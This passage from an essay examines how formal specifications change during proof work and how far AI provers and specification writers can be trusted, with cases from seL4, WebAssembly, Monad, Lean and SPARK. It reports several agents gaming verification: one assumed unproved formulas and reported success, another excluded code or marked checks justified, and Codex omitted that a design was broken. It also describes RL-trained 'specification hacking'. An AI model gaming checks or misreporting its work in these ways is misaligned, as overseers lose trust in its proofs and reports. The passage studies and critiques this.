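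Murray and colleagues had to prove that these assumptions close the leaks. Anyone who builds on seL4 and wants the guarantee must also satisfy the assumptions. Device drivers have to poll devices instead of waiting for interrupts, and the channels between partitions have to stay in place once the system is running. The theorem doesn't cover timing leaks, such as those from shared caches.

### A language standard and a blockchain

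Attempted proofs have also changed specifications that many organizations rely on. WebAssembly is a low-level language that runs in web browsers and is usually compiled from a language such as C. A working group with members from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla wrote its draft standard, which describes the language in both English and formal rules. The group stated that the type system was sound, meaning that it has two properties. Preservation means that taking a step never changes a program's type. Progress means that a well-typed program has finished, has stopped with an error called a trap, or can take another step.

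No proof of either property was available until Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, translated the rules into Isabelle and set out to prove both. According to the slides for Watt's *Mechanising WebAssembly*, the progress property as the draft stated it had a trivial counterexample. The working group made three significant corrections as a result of the attempt:

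- A trap, caused for example by division by zero, should end the whole program. Under the draft's rules, execution could get stuck before the trap had passed through all the enclosing blocks and function calls. Watt sent the group a counterexample and a solution, which it adopted.
- The type system accepted a return instruction outside any function, although the group had meant to reject it. Watt modeled several possible fixes. In the final one, the rules keep track of how many values a block or function returns, and a return instruction jumps directly out of the function.
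- WebAssembly programs can call functions supplied by their environment, such as the browser. The draft required these functions to preserve certain invariants, but a function could obey all of them and still crash a well-typed program. The group rewrote this part of the specification entirely.

The group made these corrections before the first official version of the standard came out in 2019. The corrections changed the definitions that the soundness theorem uses, and therefore the language that browser makers had to implement. The wording of the theorem stayed the same, so someone who checked only that would have missed all three corrections.

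In a more recent case, the Monad blockchain, an AI system did most of the proving. One part of Monad, the consensus, selects the transactions for each block, and another part executes them later. The consensus can check a transaction only against account balances from three blocks earlier, and the sender may have spent the money since. Execution therefore protects a reserve of 10 MON, Monad's currency, in each account. With some exceptions, the account can use this reserve only for fees. The top-level specification is that the sender of every transaction the consensus accepts can pay its fee when execution reaches it. As of June 2026, a violation would halt the chain.

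Category Labs had spent four person-weeks in 2025 proving this property by hand for a model of the design. It later considered letting users choose their own reserve, with changes taking effect after three blocks. A mistake in the design document allowed the consensus to accept a transaction that could not pay its fee during the three blocks after an increase took effect.

The likely reason is that the consensus already used the higher reserve, while its latest balance dated from when execution still protected only the lower one. Suppose a user with 20 MON raises the reserve from 10 to 20, then spends 10 MON before the change takes effect, leaving 10. The consensus still uses the old balance of 20, treats all of it as available for fees, and accepts a transaction with a fee of 15.

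In January 2026, Category Labs had Codex, running GPT-5.2, extend the formal model to allow adjustable reserves. Codex produced the new model and proved the property almost automatically. However, it had verified its own design, which was stricter than the one in the document. When asked to compare the two, Codex correctly answered that its own design allowed less, but did not mention that the document's design was broken. When someone explicitly asked for a counterexample, it found one on the first attempt. Without that request, the company might have had a valid theorem about one design and a document specifying a different one for its programmers to build.

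A stuck proof can reveal that a specification is too strong, but not that it is too weak, because a weaker one is easier to prove. For example, a blockchain that accepted no transactions would satisfy the property about fees. Someone has to think of the missing requirements. An internal review at Category Labs found that execution was canceling some transactions unnecessarily, which the proof had not revealed. The company now says it should also have proved that execution cancels a transaction only when a later fee might otherwise go unpaid.

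### Would better specifications prevent the changes?

Long before AI provers, William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) against the idea that the specification should be finished before anyone starts building, for two reasons. First, the available technology may force a change. A programmer who stores a stack in an array gives it a maximum depth, and the specification then has to include that limit. Second, an implementation may suggest a useful addition. If the programmer of a text editor builds the search command from an existing pattern-matching routine, the command might as well support wildcards, even though nobody asked for them.

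Their examples come from programming, but proofs have both effects. The maximum depth of the stack is the same kind of limit as the 34 restrictions that the C proof added to seL4's specifications. As an example of the second effect, Category Labs found during its proof work that accounts that have become smart contracts don't need a reserve, because they are not expected to send transactions and pay fees themselves. The company then relaxed the rule, so users can do slightly more than the original design allowed.

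In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) describes something similar in mathematics. He argues that informal mathematics grows more by improving guesses through criticism than by accumulating theorems that are beyond doubt. His example is the conjecture that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6. In the proof he discusses, one imagines the solid as a hollow rubber surface, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat.

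A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it is a counterexample, since it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F = 4, not 2. The proof fails because the solid's surface is two separate pieces, and removing one face does not make it possible to stretch the rest flat. Mathematicians could refuse to count it as a proper solid, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Lakatos prefers to turn the failed step into a condition, so that the theorem covers only solids whose surface can be stretched flat once one face is removed. The summary quoted in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) describes the outcome as an improved conjecture whose main new feature is a "proof-generated concept".

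The restriction that the sum be at most 255 and the assumption about interrupts in seL4 both arise in this way. In each case, the prover finds the step that fails and makes its success a condition of the theorem. The comparison has limits, because an extra condition makes a mathematical theorem less general, but in software somebody else must also ensure that the condition holds. Lakatos's method also starts from counterexamples, while about half of the changes in seL4's first refinement only made the proof easier.

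People who favor writing the specification first can reply that the first specification was bad and that more care would have avoided these changes. This is mostly right for plain bugs, which account for about half of the 500 changes in seL4's first refinement and probably all three problems in WebAssembly. Careful reviewers could have found many of these bugs before anyone attempted a proof, and AI systems are making such review easier.

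In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed the mistake about adjustable reserves when it reviewed the design document, but found it while attempting a proof. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 found it by review alone, but missed a seemingly simpler mistake in an earlier version of Monad's design. Category Labs warns that its sample is too small for firm conclusions.

The reply works much less well for the 34 restrictions. Users did not ask for a maximum size of address space identifiers, so a specification based purely on their needs would not mention one. The team had also tried to anticipate such limits. The abstract specification mostly uses fixed-size machine words instead of ordinary numbers, partly to make size restrictions visible, and the executable specification already limits each capability to 64 bits. The C proof still turned up 34 more. Perhaps more experienced specifiers could have listed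 them all in advance, but they would have had to work out the C data structures first. They would then have been designing the implementation before finishing the specification, as Swartout and Balzer said would happen.

The changes for confidentiality are similar. A specification written with that theorem in mind from the start might have been more deterministic, but the details that the original, looser specification lacked were facts about the kernel's C memory. The original was not a mistake either, since it was accurate and had supported a complete proof of functional correctness.

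The changes made for convenience, about 250 in the first refinement and 44 in the second, are the hardest to assess. The earlier wording may have been correct, so better authors could have avoided these changes only by knowing how the proof would go. But the changes also depended on how much human work a proof took. An AI prover that can write longer proofs may not need many of them, which would fit Wang and colleagues' advice to keep the most natural specification and let the machine find the extra lemmas. The specification would still have to state the limits that users need to know about.

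In seL4's C proof, those limits amounted to 34 changes in just under three person-years of work, or about one per person-month. Reviewing that many changes would take little time, but the prover has to report them, and Codex did not do so until someone asked.

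## Which invented statements a person has to read

Anyone who relies on a verified system has to read its top-level specification, including any limits the proof added. seL4's proof also contains more than 150 invariants, and the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains hundreds of thousands of lemmas and definitions. A machine's ability to invent such statements would help much less if people had to read them all, but there is a good argument that nobody has to read most of them.

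### Why a lemma needs no reader

A finished proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of the logic. The proof checker verifies this for each statement in order. If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from true statements to a false one, every statement on the list is true, including the last one, which is the theorem. This holds regardless of what the intermediate statements are about or why the prover chose them.

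A false lemma can't get into a finished proof, because no series of valid steps leads to it. A true but useless lemma only makes the list of lemmas longer. A lemma may be weaker than it looks. Suppose an AI prover uses the name "sum_correct" for a lemma that states only that the sum of an empty list is 0. The name might fool a person, but later steps can use only the statement. Likewise, the narrow versions of Mazur's and Ribet's theorems in the Fermat proof don't undermine its final theorem.

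The same goes for the other kinds of invented statement. A verifier applies the three tests to a loop invariant no matter who proposed it, and seL4's executable specification doesn't appear in the final theorem. Even a badly chosen definition is harmless as long as only lemmas use it.

The argument assumes that the checker is sound, the axioms are true, and the final theorem means what people think it means. People have to judge the axioms and the theorem by reading them, but a program can make sure they are reading the right ones.

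### Comparing the theorem with a protected copy

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

The quickest check is a Lean command that lists all the axioms a theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas. Lean turns every gap in a proof into a special axiom, so a gap in any of those lemmas also appears in the list. Most proofs need only three standard axioms.

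A theorem in a Lean file can look right but mean something else, because the file can introduce its own notation and definitions. Building the file can also run arbitrary code, which could alter the user's own copy of the theorem.

Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator against such attacks. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, explains how it works. A person first writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with a placeholder instead of a proof, and lists the permitted axioms. The prover submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. The tool then takes four steps:

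1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which keeps their code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the results.
2. It checks that everything the theorem's statement uses has the same definition in both files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the whole solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through an independent kernel called nanoda.

The challenge file contains no lemmas, so the solution may add any number of them, as long as the prover can prove each one. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers uses comparator to verify solutions automatically.

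On the day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran similar checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that nanoda accepted the full proof in under half an hour. A separate program that does the same matching as comparator confirmed the five statements. Sutherland also compared 8,322 files of Lean's mathematical library with the official copies, byte for byte. A changed definition in the library could change what the theorem means.

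Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came only as Lean code, without a paper. Nobody could have read the 17 million lines in a day, yet the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof the day after its release, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

People did have to read the twenty-odd lines that state the result. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. The line about the zeta function comes from Lean's library, and others had already reviewed it closely. Three lines about its relatives, the Dirichlet L-functions, are new. Two of these need a strict inequality to exclude zeros whose real part is exactly 0, which exist and do not lie on the line the hypothesis is about. If Alpöge had written "at least 0" instead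 of "greater than 0", the theorem would have been false and Claude could not have proved it. A mistake in the other direction would have been more dangerous, because a theorem that covered only zeros with real parts between 1/4 and 3/4 would be much weaker, and every kernel would still accept it.

### What is left to read

To know what a proof about a program establishes, a person has to read:

- the statement of the final theorem;
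- every definition that the statement uses, every definition that those use, and so on down to what the logic has built in;
- the axioms, including anything that a tool accepted without proof;
- the model of the programming language and the machine;
- the assumptions, such as preconditions and claims about the environment.

The model and the formal assumptions are usually already in the statement or its definitions, but they are easy to overlook. The contract for the summing loop looks the same whether its integers are unbounded or have 8 bits, because the difference is in the definition of addition. A proof for unbounded integers therefore doesn't cover the 8-bit program.

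CompCert, a verified C compiler, is a larger example. Its theorem is that the assembly code behaves as the C program does, provided that the compiler succeeds and the program never does anything the C standard leaves undefined. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) analyze where errors could still lead to wrong code, including in the models of C and of the assembly language and in the way the compiler calls external algorithms. To know what the theorem guarantees, a user has to understand those two models, but not the lemmas about each optimization.

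A person can sometimes skip most of what was written for a proof. For the mC2 kernel, the system call specification and the hardware model are together less than a twentieth as long as the definitions, lemmas and invariants behind the proof.

An invented definition joins the reading list as soon as the final statement uses it. Suppose someone asks an AI prover for a verified sorting function and writes the theorem, but leaves the prover to define what it means for two lists to have the same entries:

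```
theorem:    for every list xs, sort(xs) is in order
            and same(xs, sort(xs))

invented:   same(xs, ys) means that every entry of xs occurs in ys
            and every entry of ys occurs in xs
```

This definition ignores how often each entry occurs, although it looks reasonable. A function that loses an entry, turning [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2], therefore satisfies the theorem. If the person had also written the definition, requiring each entry to occur equally often in both lists, the prover could still have safely used its own version of "same" in a lemma. The lemma would be true of the faulty function, but the prover could not use it to prove the theorem, because the theorem would be false of that function.

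Comparator allows challenges of this kind, which Reservoir calls definition holes. In one example, the prover must supply a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the hoped-for answer is "true" or "false". The prover can instead supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator checks the invented definition's name, type and the axioms it depends on, but not whether it answers the question. Its documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly human, for every such solution.

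### How an intermediate specification gets readers

Other invented statements never enter the final theorem, but people still come to depend on them. The most common case is a contract between two parts of a program. Suppose the procedure that adds up 8-bit entries is part of a larger verified program and requires the sum to be at most 255. The verifier checks this precondition at every call, so people who use the program do not have to know about it. If the programmer then publishes the procedure as a library and someone calls it from unverified code, no tool checks the precondition. The caller has to read the precondition, which is now a trusted statement even though its wording has not changed.

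An invariant has to hold in the system's initial state. If verified code sets up that state, the prover can show this, but if an unverified boot program or recovery procedure does, the invariant becomes a requirement on that code, and its author needs to know the invariant. Engineers may also need to know a proof's assumptions about hardware. The termination proof for mC2's lock, for example, depends on the hardware giving every processor a turn within a fixed number of steps, so an engineer who moves the kernel to another machine has to check that this still holds.

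People who maintain a verified system also need to read some of its invariants, to save themselves effort. seL4 can reuse memory after a simple pointer comparison only because of three invariants about capabilities. A programmer who doesn't know them may write a change that breaks one. The proof would fail, so the mistake wouldn't reach users, but the change could take months of work, as reply capabilities did. Callers and hardware engineers, by contrast, read contracts because no proof protects them. If AI provers reduce the work lost to failed attempts, maintainers will have less need to read invariants, but callers will still have to read preconditions.

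A second proof can make it unnecessary again for a person to read a contract. Appel, Beringer and colleagues (2017), in *Position paper*, use the term deep specification somewhat differently from Gu and colleagues, to mean a specification that is rich, two-sided, formal and live. Pierce (2019), in *The Science of Deep Specification*, explains that a rich specification precisely expresses the intended behavior of complex software, and that a live one is automatically checked against the actual code, not just a model. A specification is two-sided if both its implementors and its clients have used it.

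To see why the second side matters, consider a kernel written in C and compiled by a verified compiler:

```
kernel proof:     the C program refines the kernel's specification
compiler proof:   the machine code refines the C program
together:         the machine code refines the kernel's specification
```

The kernel proof and the compiler proof both need a definition of what C programs do. If they use the same one, the combined theorem doesn't mention it, and the kernel's users no longer have to read it. Suppose the definition gave the wrong result for dividing negative numbers. The kernel proof would rely on that result, but the compiler proof would succeed only if the compiled code produced it too. The kernel would still meet its specification, although the compiler would also divide negative numbers incorrectly in other C programs.

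This works only if the two definitions match, and they often don't. The CertiKOS proofs needed a different version of C from the one CompCert provided, because the CompCert team had designed and tested its definition mainly by proving a compiler correct. Pierce gives seL4 as another example, apparently referring to the changes that the confidentiality proof required. The earlier proof had used the kernel's specification only from the implementor's side.

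Pierce's project aimed to connect a web server, an operating system and a processor in a single theorem, so that a reader would have to judge only the description of the web service at the top and the model of the circuits at the bottom. The connections between the parts were still unfinished in 2019.

### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes. IronFleet, which has a proof in Dafny, and Verdi's Raft implementation, the one with 90 invariants, both run copies of a program on several machines. Chapar stores data under causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees the effect of an update must also see the update.

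The verified code in such a system can reach the network and the disk only through a shim layer, which is unverified code that calls the operating system. The proof contains assumptions about how this layer behaves.

| Location of bugs | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
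| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, where most of the invented invariants are, but found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a one-year sample of bug reports for four widely known unverified systems. Those systems are much larger and have many more users, so the totals are not comparable, but finding no mistakes in the verified protocols is still impressive. It also fits the argument that nobody has to read the invariants.

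Most of the bugs came from assumptions that the running system did not satisfy. Chapar's proof assumes that the network delivers every message once, but its shim layer used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated packet could restore an old value, so that a client saw a reply to a request but not the request. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties stated in the proof. But a correct theorem helps little if nobody checks that its assumptions hold.

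After a crash, Verdi's recovery code had to rebuild the state that the proof relied on. When it saved a new snapshot, it truncated the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between destroyed data. Another bug was in code generated from the verified part of Verdi. If one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function ran out of stack memory and the server crashed. The proof did not cover how much stack memory the code used.

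The specification bug in IronFleet was a missing requirement that the server execute repeated requests only once. The server recognized repeats and did this anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. The developers knew about the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they understood linearizability differently, and they added a comment to make this clear.

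To confirm the gap, Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one request could take the counter to any value. They used the specification as a client would, and this one lemma exposed the gap that the proof of the whole server had not.

Because of one tool bug, IronFleet's build program could report that verification had succeeded when the solver had crashed, even for a program that asserted "false". The bug was in the code that read the verifier's output, not in the part that checks proofs. Fonseca and colleagues note that the components with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on.

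These three systems are old prototypes and a small sample. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a more recent report from the testing company Antithesis, makes the related point that when programmers write Raft code by hand from a formal model, the code is only as sound as their assumptions.

### Verified security software written by agents

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) tested how much of the coding and proving AI agents could take over. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write cryptographic routines, network protocols and a secure messaging client in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language that the verifier GNATprove can analyze. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. Given a standard or a plain-language description, they wrote the contracts, code, invariants and tests, and used GNATprove's error messages to fix what failed.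 A human supervisor set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps.

GNATprove proved 49,280 formulas about roughly 78,000 lines of code, including a small hash map written by a person. For some routines, such as the SHA-2 hash functions and the AES cipher, the proofs established that the code computes the right function. For all the post-quantum schemes and network protocols, they established mainly that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array, which could also be true of an encryption routine that always returned zeros.

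Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees. One was FrodoKEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key and should resist quantum computers. It took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable version. Philipp reduces this 40-fold difference to 20-fold to allow for review and for developing the agents' instructions, and warns that this single comparison is only illustrative.

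Some defects remained after the proofs. FrodoKEM's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the error. Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the specification seems closer to missing than wrong, since the FrodoKEM proof covered only run-time errors.

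The error in the agent's code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, was harder to notice. Each session key is a hash of several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The connection appeared to work until the first encrypted packet, which the agent's code and OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, decrypted differently. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without error because both would have made the same mistake. Reading the contracts would not have revealed the mistake either, because none of them mentioned the order, so someone would have had to compare the code with the standard.

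Timing is a third gap. A routine may compute the right result but take longer for some secret keys than for others, which can help an attacker guess the key. Proofs about results cannot rule this out, so Philipp tested timing separately.

None of the defects Philipp describes was in a loop invariant or a proved lemma, so reading more of the proof would not have helped. But the agents also wrote the contracts that state what the code should do, and Philipp considers reviewing these contracts against the standards the most important human task. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish their standards in a formal language, which would reduce this work. A person also needs to review the contracts for the unverified code that opens network connections and supplies random numbers, because GNATprove uses them to check the callers but never examines that code.

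Human review did catch one problem inside a proof. In an early version of ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme, the agent could not prove some formulas, so it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent excluded code from verification in many places. AdaCore, which develops SPARK tools, describes an agent that marked checks as justified when it could not prove them.

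The argument for leaving lemmas unread doesn't cover a lemma that is assumed without proof, because that lemma has become an axiom. Philipp relied on instructions and human review to limit which code was excluded from verification, rather than an automatic ban, because network code sometimes has to be excluded. A tool could still list every assumption and exclusion, as Lean lists axioms, so that a person would have to read only those.

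## What AI provers do when they may change the statement

Philipp's agent assumed formulas that it could not prove. A prover can also finish by changing the theorem. A list of assumptions does not reveal this change, because the new theorem may have a complete and correct proof. A checker accepts both a hard proof of the intended statement and an easy proof of a simpler one. As Tolmach and Klaus warn, an agent rewarded for finishing proofs therefore has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

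An agent can change what a theorem means without intending to deceive. Training reinforces whatever led to an accepted proof, and an agent that edits a file until the error messages stop may never check the theorem against its intended meaning.

### Four ways to make a theorem easier

If a procedure is meant to sort any array of numbers without losing or adding entries, a prover could make the theorem about it easier to prove in four ways.

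| Change | New theorem | Code that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker postcondition | the result has as many entries as the input | code that returns its input unchanged |
| Added precondition | the result is correct for arrays with at most one entry | code that returns its input unchanged |
| Vacuous hypothesis | the result is correct if the array's length is below 0 | any code at all |
| Model that departs from the code | a mathematical function, written to imitate the code, sorts every array | any code, if the function imitates it badly |

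An added precondition may be a reasonable limit, as in some of the overflow repairs, but a vacuous hypothesis never is. Verified code that calls the procedure would expose a vacuous hypothesis, because no call could satisfy it, but a top-level theorem often has no verified callers. A model that departs from what it is meant to describe is harder to spot, because the theorem's wording can stay exactly as a person wrote it.

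A mistake in a statement can make it impossible to prove or trivial to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is correct. Another omits the requirement that the set is nonempty, which makes it false because an empty set has no point where the function could attain a maximum. The third swaps two quantifiers, so it states only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivial because x can be y.

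Lean accepts all three as well-formed. A prover will get stuck on the second, so someone may notice the mistake, but it will prove the third in one line.

### Errors that disappear in translation

Much of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers call the translation of ordinary statements into a formal language autoformalization. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested whether translators preserve mistakes. One input was the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right number is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. Kimina, a model trained to write Lean statements, returned this:

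```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, and none of them is 5. So the hypothesis is impossible, and anything follows from it, including the false claim. When the step contained the right number, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors, and used a language model to make each one false with a slight change. Each translator put both versions into Lean, and a prover then tried to prove or refute the results. If a false step becomes a provable theorem, the translator has removed the error, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

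All four specialized translators did this often. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, had the highest rate on the three hardest of the four problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it less. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training for provable output teaches the specialized models to repair mistakes. This is plausible, but the small size of those models, 7 or 8 billion parameters, may explain part of the difference. The test misses some errors. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

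A system that translates proofs into Lean can remove errors from a statement before anyone attempts to prove it, because Lean must accept the statement first. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs step by step. Experts judged 2% of its translations of correct steps unfaithful, compared with 18% of its translations of incorrect steps. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as omitting a transpose, which left the matrix sizes mismatched in a product. Lean rejects such a statement as ill-formed, and the system kept revising the translation until Lean accepted it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

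*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured the effect of such feedback on 227 statements from university textbooks. Its agent, based on GPT-5.2, could look up definitions, request drafts from a specialized model and send its attempts to Lean. It produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections, so real errors account for at least 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures.

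Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed statements, and the judges accepted 45 as faithful. With Lean's feedback alone, it produced 203, and they accepted 127. Feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted statements, but the number rejected also rose, from 9 to 76.

Some of these errors come from conventions that a reader might not know. One textbook statement is that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity. The agent's theorem was false because it left out the requirement that the matrices be invertible.

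Newer models do much better on this benchmark. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra produced well-formed Lean for 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5 for 96.0%. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 of their translations, but newer models reviewed these and found only 4 real errors. The true error rates are uncertain, since nobody reviewed the accepted translations, the textbooks are public, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. Still, plain mistranslation of textbook mathematics seems to be becoming rare.

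### Training on contracts with gaps

The clearest experiment on the incentive comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a thesis supervised by Tegmark. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs by rewarding it when the verifier accepted them. Tan expected that the model might tamper with the statement, so it earned the full reward of 1 only if the program verified, every precondition and postcondition matched the original, and the program contained no command that switches checking off. A program that compiled but did not verify earned 0.1.

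On 265 tasks that Tan kept out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to as much as 0.581. Tan read the programs for five of these tasks. They had become short and repetitive, and many exploited the contracts. For a task about packing cowbells, the only postcondition was that the result is at least 0, and the program returned 0. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its contract contained a helper function that computes this area, and the program just called that function.

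Tan calls both cases specification hacking. The model had not changed the statements, and the verifier was right to accept the programs, because the contracts had been inadequate from the start. The cases differ for a user, since returning 0 is wrong but calling the helper gives the right answer, as calling the slow Fibonacci function in Dafny's guide would. Calling the helper mainly harms training, because the model learns little about writing algorithms or proofs.

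Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149. In a similar training run on the kept tasks, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The lower peak does not measure how much of the first result was hacking, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new set drew on more sources. The model made real progress on the filtered tasks when it could respond to the verifier's messages during training, with the share of programs that verified rising from 9.7% to 31.1%.

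### Contracts written from a description

A model that only writes specifications, with no proof to finish, has nothing to gain from weakening them. Its errors show how much can go wrong through ordinary mistakes. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, gave agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asked for a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. A simplified example asks for the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent. Agarwal and colleagues list four faulty specifications for it:

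- the precondition requires every entry to be larger than the one before, which excludes lists with repeated entries;
- the precondition does not require the list to be sorted;
- the postcondition does not allow −1;
- the postcondition accepts any position of the number, not only the first.

The first fault is an added precondition, and the last is a weaker postcondition. The second and third make the specification too strong, so a correct program may fail to verify.

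Verus cannot normally run its specifications, so Agarwal and colleagues extended it to turn them into executable checks. They tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs, including cases that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, while the other leading models did so on 51.1% to 57.8%. A language model acting as judge approved 26% of the specifications that the tests had exposed as faulty.

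*VerusEval* (2026) examines contracts that models wrote together with proofs that Verus accepted. Input-output tests still rejected 23.6% of these contracts. A prover could show that only 63.2% of the contracts that passed the tests were equivalent to a reference contract. Some of the others may also be equivalent, since a failed proof does not show that two contracts differ.

When code already exists, a model may also describe what the code does instead of what it should do. If the code has a bug, the resulting contract is easy to prove and makes the bug look intended. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines contracts that models wrote for faulty programs. In one comparison, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 contracts that followed the faulty code and 12 that were too weak. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a well-formed contract that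 matched the requirements.

### Models that follow the textbook

When a statement about a distributed system is wrong, the error is often in the model of the program. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?* opens with an example of asking Claude for a TLA+ model of the Raft code in etcd, a distributed data store. The result passed the syntax check and ran in a model checker, but it was essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper and described very little of etcd itself.

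The researchers then built SysMoBench, a benchmark of eleven systems. They recorded real runs, split them into single steps with the state before and after each, and tested whether the AI-written model allowed each step. Leading language models scored near 100% on syntax, but averaged only about 46% on agreement with the code and 41% on invariants.

One error was in Claude Sonnet's model of leader election in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other distributed programs. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later election round, it advances its own round counter before processing the message. In Sonnet's model, the server could not process such a message. This adds a precondition to the description of a single step, where someone reading the theorem would not look for it. A proof that this model never elects two leaders would not cover states that the real servers enter in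 every election.

These scores come from language models that were not run as agents. Specula, an agent the same team is developing for this task, now gets full scores on both agreement and invariants. But the test covers only steps that occur in the recorded runs. In one case, no recorded run used a particular lock operation, so that part of the model was not tested.

### High scores on small programs

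Agents can also write specifications very well. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three agents on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 short programming problems. The agent reads a description and writes a specification without seeing the human-written reference. CLEVER accepts the specification only if the agent can then prove it equivalent to the reference.

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote arguably valid specifications for 159 problems, or 98.8%. On the 80 problems with a sound reference, it proved equivalence for 65, or 81.3%. Sorting all 161 problems explains most of the gap between the two figures:

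- for 65, the reference was sound and Claude proved equivalence;
- for 13, the reference was sound, but Claude's specification was a different reasonable reading of the description;
- for 81, the reference or a definition it used was faulty;
- for 2, Claude wrote no valid specification.

The first three groups make up the 159. The different readings were mostly about edge cases, such as what should happen with an empty list. The faulty references are more surprising, since people had written them. In 15 cases, the reference had "P and Q" where it should have had "if P, then Q". For example, a specification might be meant to require that if a list is nonempty, the result is its largest entry. Written with "and", it requires every list to be nonempty, so no program can satisfy it.

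The two figures also rest on different evidence. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every fault that Sosso and colleagues reported in the benchmark. But Claude judged whether its own specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its work. So 81.3% is the safer figure, but it penalizes reasonable readings that differ from the reference.

The agents could report that a task contained an error instead of completing it. Whenever any of the three blamed the reference during a proof, the audit also found a fault in it. But these reports covered only about half of the faulty references. In 34 other cases, Claude proved a program correct against a faulty reference, more often when the fault made the reference weaker.

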